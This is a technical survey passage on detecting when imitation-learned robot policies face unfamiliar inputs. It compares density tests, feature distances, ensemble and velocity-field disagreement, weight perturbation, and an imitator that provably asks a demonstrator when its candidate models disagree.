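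where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. The test rejects the batch if the result exceeds a threshold, which comes from repeating the calculation on random batches of held-out familiar data.

For one input in the 1,000-dimensional example, the result is $|r^2 - 1000|/2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin. It is nearly always below 70 for real samples but 500 at the origin, so the test flags the origin, which a simple density threshold misses. It still fails to flag a point with 31.6 in its first coordinate and 0 in the other 999, which scores close to 0 even though no real sample would look like that.

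The table gives the share of batches that the test rejected. With the flows used here, the test rejected about 1% to 2% of familiar batches. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet contains a broad range of photographs.

| Flow trained on | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
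| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test works well on large batches, but a robot's monitor has to evaluate the current input. It can't simply pool the last 25 camera frames, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the test assumes independent inputs. In some cases, even large batches didn't help. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow on photographs of celebrities' faces, it gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of densities as faces, so no test that uses only the density can separate the two.

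Another approach is to compare two densities. Ren and colleagues (2019) train a second model $q$ on perturbed versions of the training data, so that it captures mostly background, and use the likelihood ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ as the score. Features that raise an image's density under both models, such as low contrast, should largely cancel. The ratio also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection, since re-encoding the data multiplies both densities by the same factor. But choosing $q$ amounts to guessing how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones.

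Neither reply resolved the problem. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) reports that the densities of unfamiliar images also depend on the prior, the reference distribution the designer chooses for $z$. It also mentions training on selected outliers to lower their density, but this remedy may share the weakness of Li and colleagues' "anything else" category. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) still describes the same failure, particularly for images simpler than the training data. Recent work on robots has mostly moved from the density of raw images to scores computed from a network's features.

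### Distances between features

A feature distance needs no density model. The monitor stores the imitator's features for the demonstrations and measures how far the features of a new input are from them. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector $z$ is from the average $\mu$ of the stored ones, relative to how much they vary in that direction:

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)},$$

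where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, a shift of 5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. A nearest-neighbor score is the distance to the closest stored vector, or to the $k$-th closest. The two can disagree completely. If the demonstrations come from two very different kitchens, a point halfway between the two clusters of features has a Mahalanobis distance of about 0 although nothing like it was ever recorded, while its nearest neighbor is far away.

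Keller and colleagues use a score that behaves like a smooth nearest-neighbor distance. Their kernel-variance head is a calculation that runs on the features of an already trained policy and leaves the policy unchanged. It first rescales the features as the Mahalanobis distance does. The similarity of two rescaled feature vectors is

$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

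which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, on a scale set by $\ell$. The score is

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z),$$

where $Z$ is the set of stored vectors, $k(z,Z)$ lists the similarity of $z$ to each of them, $K$ holds their similarities to one another, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The same expression gives the remaining uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, after it has observed the function at the stored points.

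With only one stored vector, the score simplifies to $1 - k^2/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda = 0.001$, it is 0.001 at the stored vector, 0.63 at distance $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$. Storing a thousand copies of the same vector leaves the last two values practically unchanged, because the matrix $K$ accounts for the repetition. The score therefore depends on whether the demonstrations cover an input, and hardly at all on how often they do. It also doesn't use the demonstrators' actions, so it doesn't rise when they pass an obstacle on different sides. For the same reason, it can't detect that the policy never learned the right action for a well-covered input.

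### The comparison on LIBERO-10

Keller and colleagues tested the method on SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, in LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks with written instructions. One head used features from the vision-language backbone, and another used features from the network that generates the actions. They compared the method mainly with a score that measures how much two separately trained policies disagree. Each policy initially learned from 1,437 demonstrations, which covered 30 other tasks but only three of the ten test tasks.

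The table's first results column gives the rank correlation between a score's average on each task and the policy's failure rate on that task. The other columns concern referral, in which a stronger policy takes over the starting situations with the highest scores. In these columns, 0 means that selecting situations by score was no better than chance, and 1 means that it was as good as the best possible selection in hindsight. The last column compares situations only within the same task.

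| Score | Correlation with failure | Referral, all situations | Referral within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone head | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Action head | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Two-policy disagreement | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0 |

The heads matched the two-policy score in much less computing time. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of graphics-card time with the backbone head, 8.9 minutes with the action head and 38.8 minutes with two policies. Per situation, the backbone head took about 0.1 seconds and the two policies took 4.7, a difference that matters for a monitor that has to keep up with a moving robot. The heads also did about as well at choosing which new demonstrations to request. After 75 requests, the policy succeeded in 66% of runs with the backbone head, 62% with two-policy disagreement and 55% with random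 choice, though three training runs are too few to rank the first two.

The last row of the table undermines the comparison, as Keller and colleagues point out. Counting the demonstrations of each task, which requires no images, did at least as well as any score. At the start, the policy almost always failed the seven tasks it had never seen and succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on the other three. Differences between tasks accounted for 71% to 76% of the variation in outcomes, and repeatable differences between situations in the same task for only 3% to 7%, so a score could do well just by telling the tasks apart. Recognizing poor coverage is still useful, because a count wouldn't be available in a new kitchen. But a monitor usually has to judge whether a particular attempt at a known task is going wrong, and all the scores were nearly useless for that here.

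This is partly because the benchmark's starting situations are so alike. Even with more demonstrations, 44% of the variation in the policy's outcomes was between repeated runs of the same situation, and no score computed from the starting image could predict that variation.

### Unfamiliar combinations and harmless changes

Keller and colleagues therefore trained new policies on all ten tasks and deliberately altered the inputs. Across 17 kinds of change to the starting observation, the action head separated altered from normal inputs with an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the backbone head and 0.80 for the two-policy score.

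One of the changes paired a familiar scene with a familiar instruction from another task, whose objects were not in the scene. Heads attached to a single input, before the network mixes images and text, scored exactly at chance because each input was normal on its own. The backbone head scored 0.93 and the action head 1.00. A distance score can therefore detect a new combination if it uses features computed from all the inputs together.

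Inserting "do not" into the instruction during a run is like the handwritten note on the lift, because a very small change reverses what the robot should do. The action head reached an AUROC of 0.78 and the two-policy score reached 0.63. For a typo in a word that didn't name an object, which leaves the right action unchanged, the action head reached 0.97. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the typo was present from the start and the negation appeared partway through, but they don't suggest that the score rises with the importance of a change.

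Changes that the scores detected better generally did more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79 between how well a score detected a change and how much the change lowered the success rate. A blacked-out wrist camera was easy to detect and reduced success to zero. But other changes lowered success by less than 20 percentage points even though the action head detected them almost perfectly, while some rearrangements of the scene lowered it by about 40 points and the action head detected them only moderately well. Mild image noise raised the score of the wrist-camera head without lowering success. The formula compares inputs with inputs, but whether an unfamiliar input leads to failure also depends on how well the policy generalizes.

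These changes also introduced differences within a task that the scores could detect. Referral there rose to 0.46 with the action head and 0.40 with both the backbone head and the two-policy score. That result favors all three, because the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of change. The study covers one small model in one simulator, and it didn't test whether alarms during a run would come before a failure or how many successful runs they would interrupt. Keller and colleagues also didn't compare their heads with a plain Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbor distance, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate formula adds.

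### Feature collapse

Every feature distance works only if the network keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Researchers call the failure to do so feature collapse, as when Li and colleagues' classifier placed the dogs among the cats.

Designers can limit collapse by constraining how strongly each layer shrinks or stretches distances, a technique called spectral normalization. This requires retraining the imitator, which Keller and colleagues chose not to do because they wanted a method that works on any finished policy.

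Information can also be lost between the policy and the score. The backbone head averages each camera image's features over the whole image, which dilutes anything small. It then reduces 2,888 numbers to 512, and only eight of the 2,888 describe the robot's position. When Keller and colleagues shifted the reported position of the gripper by 3 cm, a head on the robot's state alone detected the change perfectly, but the backbone head had an AUROC of 0.50. A practical precaution is to run several heads on different inputs, alongside one that covers them all, although each extra head adds false alarms.

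### FAIL-Detect

Density scores have returned in robotics in modified form. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called FAIL-Detect and compares nine scores for it, none of which needs examples of failure. Two of the scores use the same flow, trained on camera-image features together with the robot's state.

The first, logpO, is the log density from the change-of-variables formula. The stretching term is hard to estimate here, because an observation contains up to 6,732 numbers. The second, logpZO, drops that term and considers only where the observation lands. The flow learns by flow matching, here from an observation $O$ to random noise $Z$, so it predicts $Z - O$ from the mixture $O + s(Z - O)$, with $s$ between 0 and 1. At run time the monitor takes one step from the observation,

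$$Z_O = O + f(O, 0),$$

and uses $\lVert Z_O \rVert^2$ as the score. Xu and colleagues reason that $Z_O$ looks like normal noise for a familiar observation and is larger for an unfamiliar one.

The one-step version may work for a different reason. At $s = 0$ the mixture contains no noise, so if the noise is independent of the observation, the network's best prediction of the noise is its average, zero. The ideal output is then $-O$ and the ideal score is 0. A high score means the network has failed to reproduce the observation with its sign reversed, which makes logpZO closer to Pomerleau's reconstruction check than to a likelihood. This would also explain why a one-sided threshold is enough, without a typicality test.

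In simulation, robots placed a square nut on a rod, moved a can to another bin, passed a hammer between two arms and assembled a frame to hang a tool. Two real robot arms folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised a camera by 10 cm partway through the simulated runs. In the real-robot tests, they crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or replaced the cleaning towel with a green one.

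The best score in each setting had a balanced accuracy averaging about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, but a user wouldn't know in advance which score would be best. The most consistent score, logpZO, ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the real robots. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for an earlier monitor that samples 256 action sequences. Xu and colleagues also observed that the learned scores sometimes responded more to simple facts about the robot than to the images, such as whether the gripper was open. Such a score could easily miss a visual cue like the note on the lift.

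Thresholds were a bigger problem than scores. Xu and colleagues set them using successful runs, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of new successful runs. In simulation, thresholds from familiar conditions still worked after the camera moved. On the real robots, most scores did worse with such thresholds when conditions changed, and in some cases nearly every successful run raised an alarm. The researchers suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may be reasonable if the purpose is to detect poor movement, but the robot did finish folding the towel.

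Their remedy was to set new thresholds using 17 to 30 successful runs in the altered conditions. This is practical for a planned change, such as a warehouse buying green towels. It can't help with an unexpected change, because the robot has no successful runs in the new conditions when it first encounters them.

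## Disagreement between models trained on the same demonstrations

A monitor can compare the actions that several imitators, all trained on the same demonstrations, choose for an input, instead of measuring how far the input is from the demonstrations. If the actions conflict, as they might on a snow-covered road, the demonstrations probably lack data for similar inputs. Researchers call the group of imitators an ensemble, each imitator a member, and the spread between the members' predictions disagreement.

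### Variance and the entropy difference

If each of $M$ members outputs a number $a_m(s)$, such as a steering angle, disagreement is the variance

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(a_m(s)-\bar a(s)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar a(s)$ is the members' average. For actions made up of several numbers, the monitor adds or averages the variances. If a member outputs a whole distribution of continuous actions, $a_m(s)$ can stand for its mean.

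For a choice between discrete actions, let $\pi_m(a \mid s)$ be the probabilities that member $m$ assigns, $\bar\pi$ their average over the members, and $H$ the entropy. Disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

$$H[\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[\pi_m(\cdot \mid s)].$$

This difference is the number of bits that one sampled action would reveal, on average, about which member had produced it.

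Suppose five members choose whether to pass the broken-down car on the left or the right.

| Situation | Probability of passing left | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.5 from all five | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Snow | 0.99 from three, 0.01 from two | 0.97 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.89 bits |
| Dry road, right side blocked | 0.99 from all five | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

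The entropy of the members' averaged prediction is almost the same on the open dry road as in snow, so a monitor that used it alone couldn't distinguish the two. On the dry road, every member predicts the same mix of human actions, and subtracting the average of the members' individual entropies removes that shared uncertainty. In snow, each member puts nearly all its probability on one action, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between members.

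Variance gives the same result if the monitor compares members' means. With left coded as $-1$ and right as $+1$, every member's mean on the open dry road is 0, so the variance is 0. In snow it is 0.92. But if the monitor draws one random action from each member, the expected variance is 0.80 on the dry road and 0.95 in snow, because the sampled actions also reflect the demonstrators' own split between left and right. Comparing means can also miss a disagreement, since a member that passes on each side half the time and a member that always drives straight ahead both have a mean of 0.

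### Why disagreement should reveal missing data

The argument for using disagreement as an alarm has three premises:

1. Where the demonstrations determine the right action, all members learn roughly that action.
2. Where they don't, models that fit them equally well can choose different actions.
3. The members that training happens to produce are diverse enough to show this difference.

If the models agree near the demonstration data, disagreement on a new input is good evidence that data are missing there. The other two premises are needed to treat agreement as evidence that the imitator is still within the demonstrators' distribution.

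Ensemble members tend to agree near their training data. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum. The pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed, so they could map where the networks agreed. The states where the networks' outputs varied least clustered around those the demonstrator had labeled. This was an easy case, because the demonstrator was a control formula that always gave the same answer in the same state. In a harder case, Keller and colleagues used the disagreement between two robot policies to choose which demonstrations to request. On average, about 6 of 75 requests were for demonstrations the policies already had, so disagreement sometimes stayed high on inputs they had trained on.

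Members can also agree by luck where there are no data. If each independently picks left or right at random, the chance that all $M$ pick the same side is $2^{-(M-1)}$. That is 1 in 2 for two members, 1 in 16 for five and 1 in 512 for ten.

Adding members to the ensemble helps only if their errors are independent, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument. If the error of member $m$ on some input is $b + e_m$, where $b$ is common to all members and $e_m$ is its own, then the difference between any two members is $e_i - e_j$. The common error $b$ cancels, so disagreement gives no information about its size, however many members there are.

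Members of an ensemble can make the same error for several reasons. Networks with the same design and training tend to discard the same details, so every member may miss the note on the lift. A shared loss can also cause shared errors. Five members trained on squared error would all steer straight at the broken-down car, and more demonstrations would make them agree more closely. Menda and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the demonstrator mostly has one preferred action in each state. Separately trained density models can also share an error, as the five models in Nalisnick and colleagues' work did.

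Ensembles of large robot policies can also share pretraining, because training several such policies from scratch is too expensive. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tune one pretrained policy several times on the same data, in a different random order each time. Every ensemble member will therefore keep any error from pretraining that fine-tuning doesn't correct. Keller and colleagues note that ensemble members often converge to similar functions even without a shared starting point.

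Designers can make the models more diverse by training each one on a random sample of the demonstrations, drawn with replacement. But a sample of the original size leaves out about 37% of the demonstrations, which may make each model a worse imitator. The proofs for one Bayesian imitator avoid the problem by assuming that its candidate models include the demonstrator's true policy, which is not guaranteed for a handful of similar networks.

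### From predicted discrepancy to doubt

The first of these run-time methods, Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger, uses a trained predictor rather than an ensemble. It predicts whether the squared difference between the imitator's steering angle and the reference driver's exceeds a tolerance. The predictor is trained partly on images held out from the imitator's training data. In every later round of training, the reference driver labels only the images that the predictor flags, which leaves far fewer images to label.

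Zhang and Cho argue that predicting trouble is simpler than driving, because the predictor may only have to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. They report that SafeDAgger queried the reference driver far less often than DAgger and produced an imitator that drove more laps without crashing. The predictor's score is close to a direct estimate of action deviation, at least for a demonstrator who always steers the same way. But the predictor was trained only on roads the reference driver had labeled. If none of those roads had snow, the labels constrain the predictor's output in snow no more than they constrain the imitator's.

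Menda and colleagues object to the fixed tolerance. A car in the middle of an empty square can safely differ widely from its demonstrator, while a car beside a wall can't, so one tolerance is too strict in the square or too loose at the wall. They want to use the imitator's own uncertainty to tighten the rule.

Their earlier method, DropoutDAgger (2017), estimated that uncertainty with a single network, using Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. If dropout is also used after training, repeated runs on the same input give different actions, and the spread of those actions gives an estimate of uncertainty. DropoutDAgger used the distribution of these actions to judge how likely the imitator was to act close to the demonstrator.

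By 2018 the same researchers had moved to ensembles. They compared ensembles with dropout on a wavy curve with only eight known points, using a Gaussian process as the standard. A ten-network ensemble gave uncertainty estimates that looked closer to the Gaussian process's than a dropout network's did, and each of its networks needed 300 passes through the data, compared with 2,400 for the dropout network. This is weak evidence, because the comparison was made by eye on one noiseless curve. Dropout is also hard to apply to a pretrained robot policy that didn't train with it, as Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

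EnsembleDAgger lets the imitator act only if two conditions hold:

$$\lVert \bar a(s) - a^*(s)\rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2(s) \le \chi.$$

Here $a^*(s)$ is the demonstrator's action, $\sigma^2(s)$ is the variance across the ensemble, and $\tau$ and $\chi$ are thresholds. Menda and colleagues call the variance "doubt", and the doubt score in HG-DAgger comes from their work. Checking the discrepancy requires the demonstrator's action, which is available during training with a demonstrator but not when the robot works alone, so only the doubt condition can serve as a run-time monitor.

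Menda and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on the pendulum, with thresholds set so that the imitator could act in the same share of states under each. The doubt condition kept the imitator near familiar states and passed control to the demonstrator at their edge. The discrepancy condition also let it act in scattered and often dangerous regions where its output happened to match the demonstrator's. A small difference between the two actions is therefore weak evidence that the imitator will continue to act correctly.

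They then trained five networks to control a simulated running robot with six action dimensions. For any given loss in the joint performance of imitator and demonstrator during training, the doubt condition produced a better imitator than the discrepancy condition. Requiring both conditions was always more cautious, and at one pair of thresholds the imitator did slightly better than with doubt alone. The simulation didn't define unsafe states, so the comparison uses the running score as a stand-in for safety.

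The method also assumes that the demonstrator keeps a margin from danger, so that unfamiliar states are riskier than familiar ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where a demonstrator has to pass close to danger to reach the goal. If a driver crosses the same narrow bridge every day, the demonstrations will include many states near its edge, so the models will disagree little there even though a small steering error would be most dangerous.

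Disagreement can also help train an imitator to stay close to its demonstrations. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) trained an ensemble on the demonstrations and used its variance as a penalty. The imitator then practiced in the environment, learning both to copy the demonstrators and to avoid states in which the ensemble disagreed. In Atari games and simulated movement tasks, it matched or clearly outperformed behavior cloning. This method reduces how often an imitator's own errors lead it away from the demonstrations, but it requires a safe place to practice and doesn't prevent changes in the environment, such as a new obstacle on the road.

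Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) applied disagreement between models to choosing a driving plan in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Each model in their ensemble scores how likely an expert driver would be to follow a proposed path, and the variance of the log scores measures disagreement about that path. One version of the planner chooses the path whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three models give one path log scores of $-1$, $-1$ and $-6$, and all three give another path $-3$. The first path has the higher average, but the planner chooses the second because no model gives it a very low score.

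The planner was tested on CARNOVEL, a set of simulated driving scenes built to differ from those in training, including roundabouts, hills, unusual turns and busy streets. It detected and recovered from some of these changes but not all. When the models disagreed too much for any path to look safe, a further version requested input from an expert driver and was updated using the response. Because the planner judges each path by the lowest score any model gives it, it can avoid a dangerous path only if at least one model scores that path low.

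### Velocity-field disagreement

Robot policies that generate action chunks by flow matching don't output probabilities that a monitor can use directly. Römer and colleagues instead measure disagreement while the actions are being generated. At each point in generation, an ensemble member takes a partly finished action sequence $A^\tau$ and outputs a velocity $v_m$, the direction in which to change it. The monitor gives two members the same $A^\tau$ and compares their velocities.

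On the dry road, two members that have both learned to pass on either side will push an unfinished sequence further in whichever direction it is already veering. They agree at every step, even though their finished actions vary. In snow, one member may push an unfinished sequence left while the other pushes it right.

Römer and colleagues derive the score from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ that is zero when they are identical. For two ideal flows,

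$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_1(A^\tau,\tau) - v_2(A^\tau,\tau)\big\rVert^2 \, d\tau,$$

where the average is over sequences that the first flow passes through on its way from noise to an action. The entropy difference defined earlier equals the average divergence of each member from the ensemble's average, and the average divergence between pairs of members is never smaller. Velocity-field disagreement therefore estimates an upper bound on the ideal measure, and only approximately, since trained networks aren't ideal flows.

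The factor $\tau/(1-\tau)$ gives late steps much more weight. With ten steps, it is 0 at the first step, 1 halfway through and 9 at the last step. If the two velocities differed by the same amount at every step, the last step would contribute 47% of the score.

A simpler score is the average distance between actions drawn independently from two members, but it can be high even when the members are identical, because demonstrators acted differently in the same situation. If passing left and passing right are coded as $-1$ and $+1$, two identical members that choose each with equal probability score 1. Across ten household tasks, Römer and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each score and the failure rate of SmolVLA, the policy that Keller and colleagues also used. The correlation was 0.71 for velocity-field disagreement, 0.50 for the distance between actions and 0.31 for action-chunk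 entropy.

Keller and colleagues' rerun supports the claim that the score tracks missing data. At the start, action-chunk entropy ranked the tasks fairly well by how few demonstrations they had, with a correlation of 0.64. Once every task had some demonstrations, that correlation fell to 0.21, while velocity-field disagreement had a correlation of 0.82. Within a task, however, disagreement on the starting image hardly predicted which runs would fail, with an AUROC of 0.55. The AUROC rose to 0.75 when the researchers deliberately altered some inputs.

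Römer and colleagues also tested the score as an alarm during runs, using two members and thresholds set on 10 to 20 successful runs per task. Balanced accuracy was 0.64 for pushing a T-shaped block in simulation under familiar conditions, 0.79 for 1,800 simulated household runs with changes such as altered cameras, lighting and layouts, and 0.73 for 152 real-robot runs with unfamiliar objects in the background. The average was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for logpZO, the best of four other monitors.

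The gain came from fewer false alarms. Velocity-field disagreement had a true-negative rate of 0.81, compared with 0.58 for logpZO and 0.54 for random network distillation. If these rates are averages over the same tests, the true-positive rates would be about 0.63 for disagreement and 0.70 for logpZO. Disagreement would then have interrupted far fewer successful runs than logpZO but missed about 37% of failures, compared with 30%. That tradeoff may be acceptable for a robot stacking bowls, but less so for one working near people.

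The household tests also left out reworded instructions, because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those runs and Römer and colleagues judged the outcomes too unbalanced for a useful comparison. Their decision is understandable, but a policy that has learned to ignore part of its instruction is probably making an error that all members of the ensemble share.

The next table shows how long the monitor took on the real robot, where the policy itself took 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk. "Steps" is the number of points in the generation process at which the monitor compares velocities, and "sequences" is the number of action sequences it compares.

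| Source of disagreement | Steps | Sequences | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two members | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two members | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| Two members | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One model and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

The robot generated a new chunk about once a second, so it had enough time to run even four members. Going from two members to four raised balanced accuracy by 0.05, which fits the worry that two members often agree by chance. Training takes more computation than running. In Keller and colleagues' rerun, keeping the second policy up to date took about 35 minutes of graphics-card time per round of new demonstrations, on top of about four hours of initial training, and larger policies would need much more.

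### Perturbing a single model

The method in the last row of the table does not require training a second policy. Römer and colleagues added random noise to the policy's weights and compared the original with the noisy copy. The noise had to reach the vision-language part of the model. Adding noise only to the part that generates actions gave a balanced accuracy of at most 0.62, and adding too much to the vision-language part lowered it to below 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

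Lee and Har build a fuller method on the same idea. They change selected weight matrices by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A B^\top,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are tall, narrow matrices of random numbers, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. The two narrow matrices have 64 columns each and take far less memory than a full random matrix. Four altered copies and the original each generate an action chunk from the same starting noise, and the score is the variance across the five chunks, averaged over the last five decisions. Using the same starting noise prevents a policy's ordinary choice between left and right from counting as disagreement. The copies stay the same throughout a run, and the robot carries out only the original's actions.

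The method also works for imitators that always return the same action for a given input, for which action-chunk entropy is zero. On one such policy, OpenVLA-OFT, it separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.958 at the best setting of $\sigma$.

The main test used $\pi_{0.5}$, a flow-matching robot policy, in 6,000 runs from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of familiar household tasks in which the objects are moved, their appearance is changed or the surroundings are altered. In a smaller test, a real robot arm had to put a black cup in a box after 50 demonstrations with a green cup. The researchers scored 30 successful and 20 failed runs.

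| Score | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, real robot | Balanced accuracy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed weights | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
| Distance to familiar clusters | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 | 0.733 |

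The comparison with the variance of sampled actions is the cleanest, because both scores use five chunks and the same formula. Changing the weights gave a higher AUROC than changing the starting noise in all 12 groups of simulated runs. This is fairly good evidence that uncertainty about the model adds useful information beyond the spread of its actions. The comparison with action-chunk entropy is much less clear, since each score had the higher AUROC in six groups and entropy was ahead in all three groups of long tasks. On the real robot, a plain novelty score beat both, possibly because only the cup's color had changed.

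Lee and Har describe the method as training-free, but they chose $\sigma$ by how well the score separated failed runs from successful ones, so the method still needs examples of failure. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot. On the robot, a value of 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40, so the simulator's setting would probably have been useless there. They report no timings, but four extra copies require four extra passes through the model at every decision.

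All five versions also stay close to one trained policy, so they will share any behavior that small changes to the weights don't remove. In one simulated failure, the policy picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been in the demonstrations, although the plate had moved. The score crossed its threshold in time. But in another group of runs with moved objects, where the policy succeeded only 21% of the time, the AUROC was 0.640 and balanced accuracy was 0.613. The altered copies may often have made the same wrong movement as the original.

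## Imitators that provably ask when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree

Ensemble members may agree because the demonstrations settle what to do or because the members share a mistake, and a disagreement score doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that avoids this problem in theory. It tracks every model of the demonstrator that it can't yet rule out, and it asks for help to the extent that those models disagree.

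This imitator has a single run with no restarts, so a crash is permanent, whereas earlier theory mostly assumed that the imitator could practice in repeated, independent episodes. At every step, it either chooses an action itself or asks the demonstrator to choose one. It never stops learning, but it asks less and less often.

### How the imitator decides

The designer starts with a finite or countably infinite list $\Pi$ of candidate models. Each model $\pi$ gives a probability to every action, given the history $h$ of everything that has happened so far. The designer gives each model a positive prior weight $w(\pi)$, and the weights add up to 1.

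The imitator then repeats four steps.

1. It updates the weights. Each time the demonstrator acts, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability which that model gave to the demonstrator's action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The result is the posterior weight $w(\pi \mid h)$. The imitator's own actions don't count, because they are not evidence about the demonstrator.
2. It selects a top set of models. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the $n$th model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of the first $n$. Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
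3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives. It performs the action itself with that probability.
4. These minimum probabilities add up to 1 or less. It uses whatever is left over as the probability of asking.

If four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, their ratios in the second step are 1, 0.33, 0.091 and 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the imitator keeps two models, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ it keeps three. A smaller $\alpha$ lets it keep more models, up to $1/\alpha$.

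In symbols, with $\Pi^\alpha_h$ for the top set, the imitator takes action $a$ on its own with probability

$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha_h} \pi(a \mid h),$$

and asks with probability

$$\theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha_h} \pi(a \mid h).$$

The table applies this to the broken-down car, with two models in the top set.

| Models' probabilities of passing left | Passes left unaided | Passes right unaided | Asks |
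|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the models all predict that demonstrators split evenly, so the imitator picks a side at random and doesn't ask. Like the entropy difference, the rule ignores aleatoric uncertainty and responds to disagreement between models.

If the true model of the demonstrator is in the top set, the minimum can't be higher than the true probability. The imitator therefore never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to do something, and it never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take.

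When the car asks, the demonstrator chooses the action, which adds to the probability of each action the demonstrator might take. Suppose the demonstrator passes left 70% of the time, as one model in the second row predicts. The car then passes left with probability $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.64$ and right with probability $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.36$, which is 1.2 times the true probability of 0.3. In general, no action becomes more than $1 + \theta$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in control.

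The imitator can detect an instance of the identification problem, though it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it has one model for each of the two groups of drivers who drive identically on dry roads. Recordings from dry roads multiply both models' weights by the same numbers, so both models stay in the top set if their prior weights were similar. At the first snowfall, one model assigns probability 1 to braking early and the other assigns it probability 0. The minimum probability across the two models is then 0 both for braking early and for not braking early, so the imitator is certain to ask. The answer rules out one of the models.

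### What the theorems guarantee

Three results matter most for a monitor. Let $\pi^d$ be the demonstrator's true policy and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions.

The first result limits how often the imitator asks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\right).$$

The cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the probability of asking shrinks to zero, but the number of questions can still grow forever. If $\theta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, for example, the cubes add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of questions in $T$ steps is about $2\sqrt{T}$. In general, the theorem implies that the expected number of questions in $T$ steps is at most $s^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

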